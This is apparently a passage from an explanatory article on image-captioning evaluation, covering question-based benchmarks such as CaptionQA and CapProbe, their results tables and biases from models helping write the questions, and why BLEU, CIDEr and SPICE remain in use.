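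Chan, Ni and colleagues didn't test their metrics against human judgments. They argue that people are poor at comparing sets of texts and that the underlying metrics already correlate with human ratings. But a program isn't necessarily better at captioning because its captions vary the way people's do, particularly for someone who needs only one caption.

The method no longer penalizes a program for writing captions as varied as people's, but it depends even more on the references. To get a perfect score, a program must reproduce the omissions and mistakes in the references as often as people make them. If every reference is generic, a program's specific captions will still be scored as different from human ones.

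### Asking questions about the picture

Another way to test a caption is to see what someone could learn from it. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, an average of 50 per image. The images include everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. A language model that can't see the image answers the questions using only the caption.

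A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. Except on yes/no questions, the model can also select the option that the caption doesn't contain the answer, which scores slightly more than a random guess would on average. With four possible answers, that is 1/4 + 0.05 = 0.30. A caption that omits a detail therefore loses less than one that gets it wrong. However, a caption with no useful information could still score about 30% on such questions.

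GPT-5 answered almost 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, scored about 9 points lower when it answered from GPT-5's captions. Some of this loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading the captions. The drop was much larger for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only 1.1 points apart when they saw the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen2.5-72B answered from their captions.

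Increasing the average caption length from 21 to 317 words raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it further to 471 words added only 0.35 points.

*CapProbe* asks even more questions per image. Huang and colleagues divided 346 images into 1,868 regions, including backgrounds such as sky and walls, and produced 25,650 questions. Here are the results for five of the 13 models they tested:

| Model | Caption length (tokens) | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
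|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% |

When the text-only model found an answer in a caption, its accuracy was about the same for every captioning model. The overall scores differ almost entirely because some captions answered more questions, and longer captions usually answered more. *CapProbe* also reports correct answers relative to caption length, and GPT-5.5 does much better than Gemini on that measure.

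The scores depend heavily on which model reads the captions. Gemini's captions scored 68.7% with Qwen3-32B, 43.3% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how readily each reader guesses. The three best captioning models ranked in the same order with all three readers.

### Who chose the questions?

A question-based test doesn't need people to write references, but someone still has to decide what a caption should mention. For *CaptionQA*, GPT-5 drafted a list of useful kinds of information and human experts revised it. GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models then wrote the questions. A question went straight into the benchmark only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the intended answer, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-5 scored almost 98% when given the images, partly because Yang and colleagues had used its answers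 to help select the questions.

For *CapProbe*, Gemini 3.1 Pro described each region, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote the questions. Three people spent a total of 200 hours checking them. Gemini then came first in the test, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may suit its way of describing pictures. GPT-5.5 came twelfth of 13, so writing questions didn't guarantee a good result. Questions from an unrelated model or from people would show how much of Gemini's lead depends on its role in making the test.

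Weighting all questions equally causes a problem similar to the one in SPICE. A question about a wall counts as much as one about the main subject, so a caption can raise its score by listing things that most readers don't need. A false statement also doesn't lower the score if no question covers it. Berger and colleagues describe an older metric, QACE, that addresses this by generating its questions from the candidate and answering them from the image or a reference.

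An advantage of question-based tests is that anyone can see and change what they reward. *CaptionQA* lists the information that counts as useful and lets researchers write a new list for another purpose. A test for blind readers could use questions that blind people have asked about similar pictures.

### Why researchers still use the old metrics

BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE are still used in 2026, particularly for short captions and datasets that already have references. Three papers from that year, *HIMEC*, *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* and *CoRe*, each use at least one of them. Image-based metrics are also spreading. For example, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore among the metrics it covers for traffic scene descriptions.

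One reason to keep the old metrics is that, once the references exist, scoring another program takes minutes, and BLEU and CIDEr don't need a neural network. This advantage disappears for a new kind of image, because collecting references is expensive and CLIPScore needs none. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 captions a minute with CLIPScore on one consumer graphics card.

The old metrics are also repeatable. The same captions, references and software settings always give the same score, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that researchers use as a judge. Open models with fixed versions avoid most of this problem. When Yang and colleagues ran their text-only reader three times, its accuracy varied by only 0.02 percentage points.

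Old results are harder to replace, because calculating a newer metric requires the program's captions. A researcher who wants to compare a new program with one from 2017 may have only the older program's published BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE scores. Comparing the two programs on those metrics is useful if both were scored under the same conditions and write captions of similar length.

Simple formulas are also easier to check, because a developer can see which n-grams or statements matched, while CLIPScore gives only a single number. Word counting doesn't rely on a captioning model, so it can't be biased towards the model that generated the test or scores the captions.

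Hessel and colleagues recommend reporting at least one metric that uses the image and a strong one that uses only references, such as SPICE. When they looked for the combination of metrics that best predicted human ratings, adding SPICE to CLIPScore and another image-based metric improved the prediction on one of the two datasets they tested.

That advice was for short, literal captions. For long ones, CIDEr is hard to justify even as a supplement, because it did poorly in *SPECS* and *CapArena*. METEOR did much better in both, so it is a safer choice for researchers who want to include an older metric.
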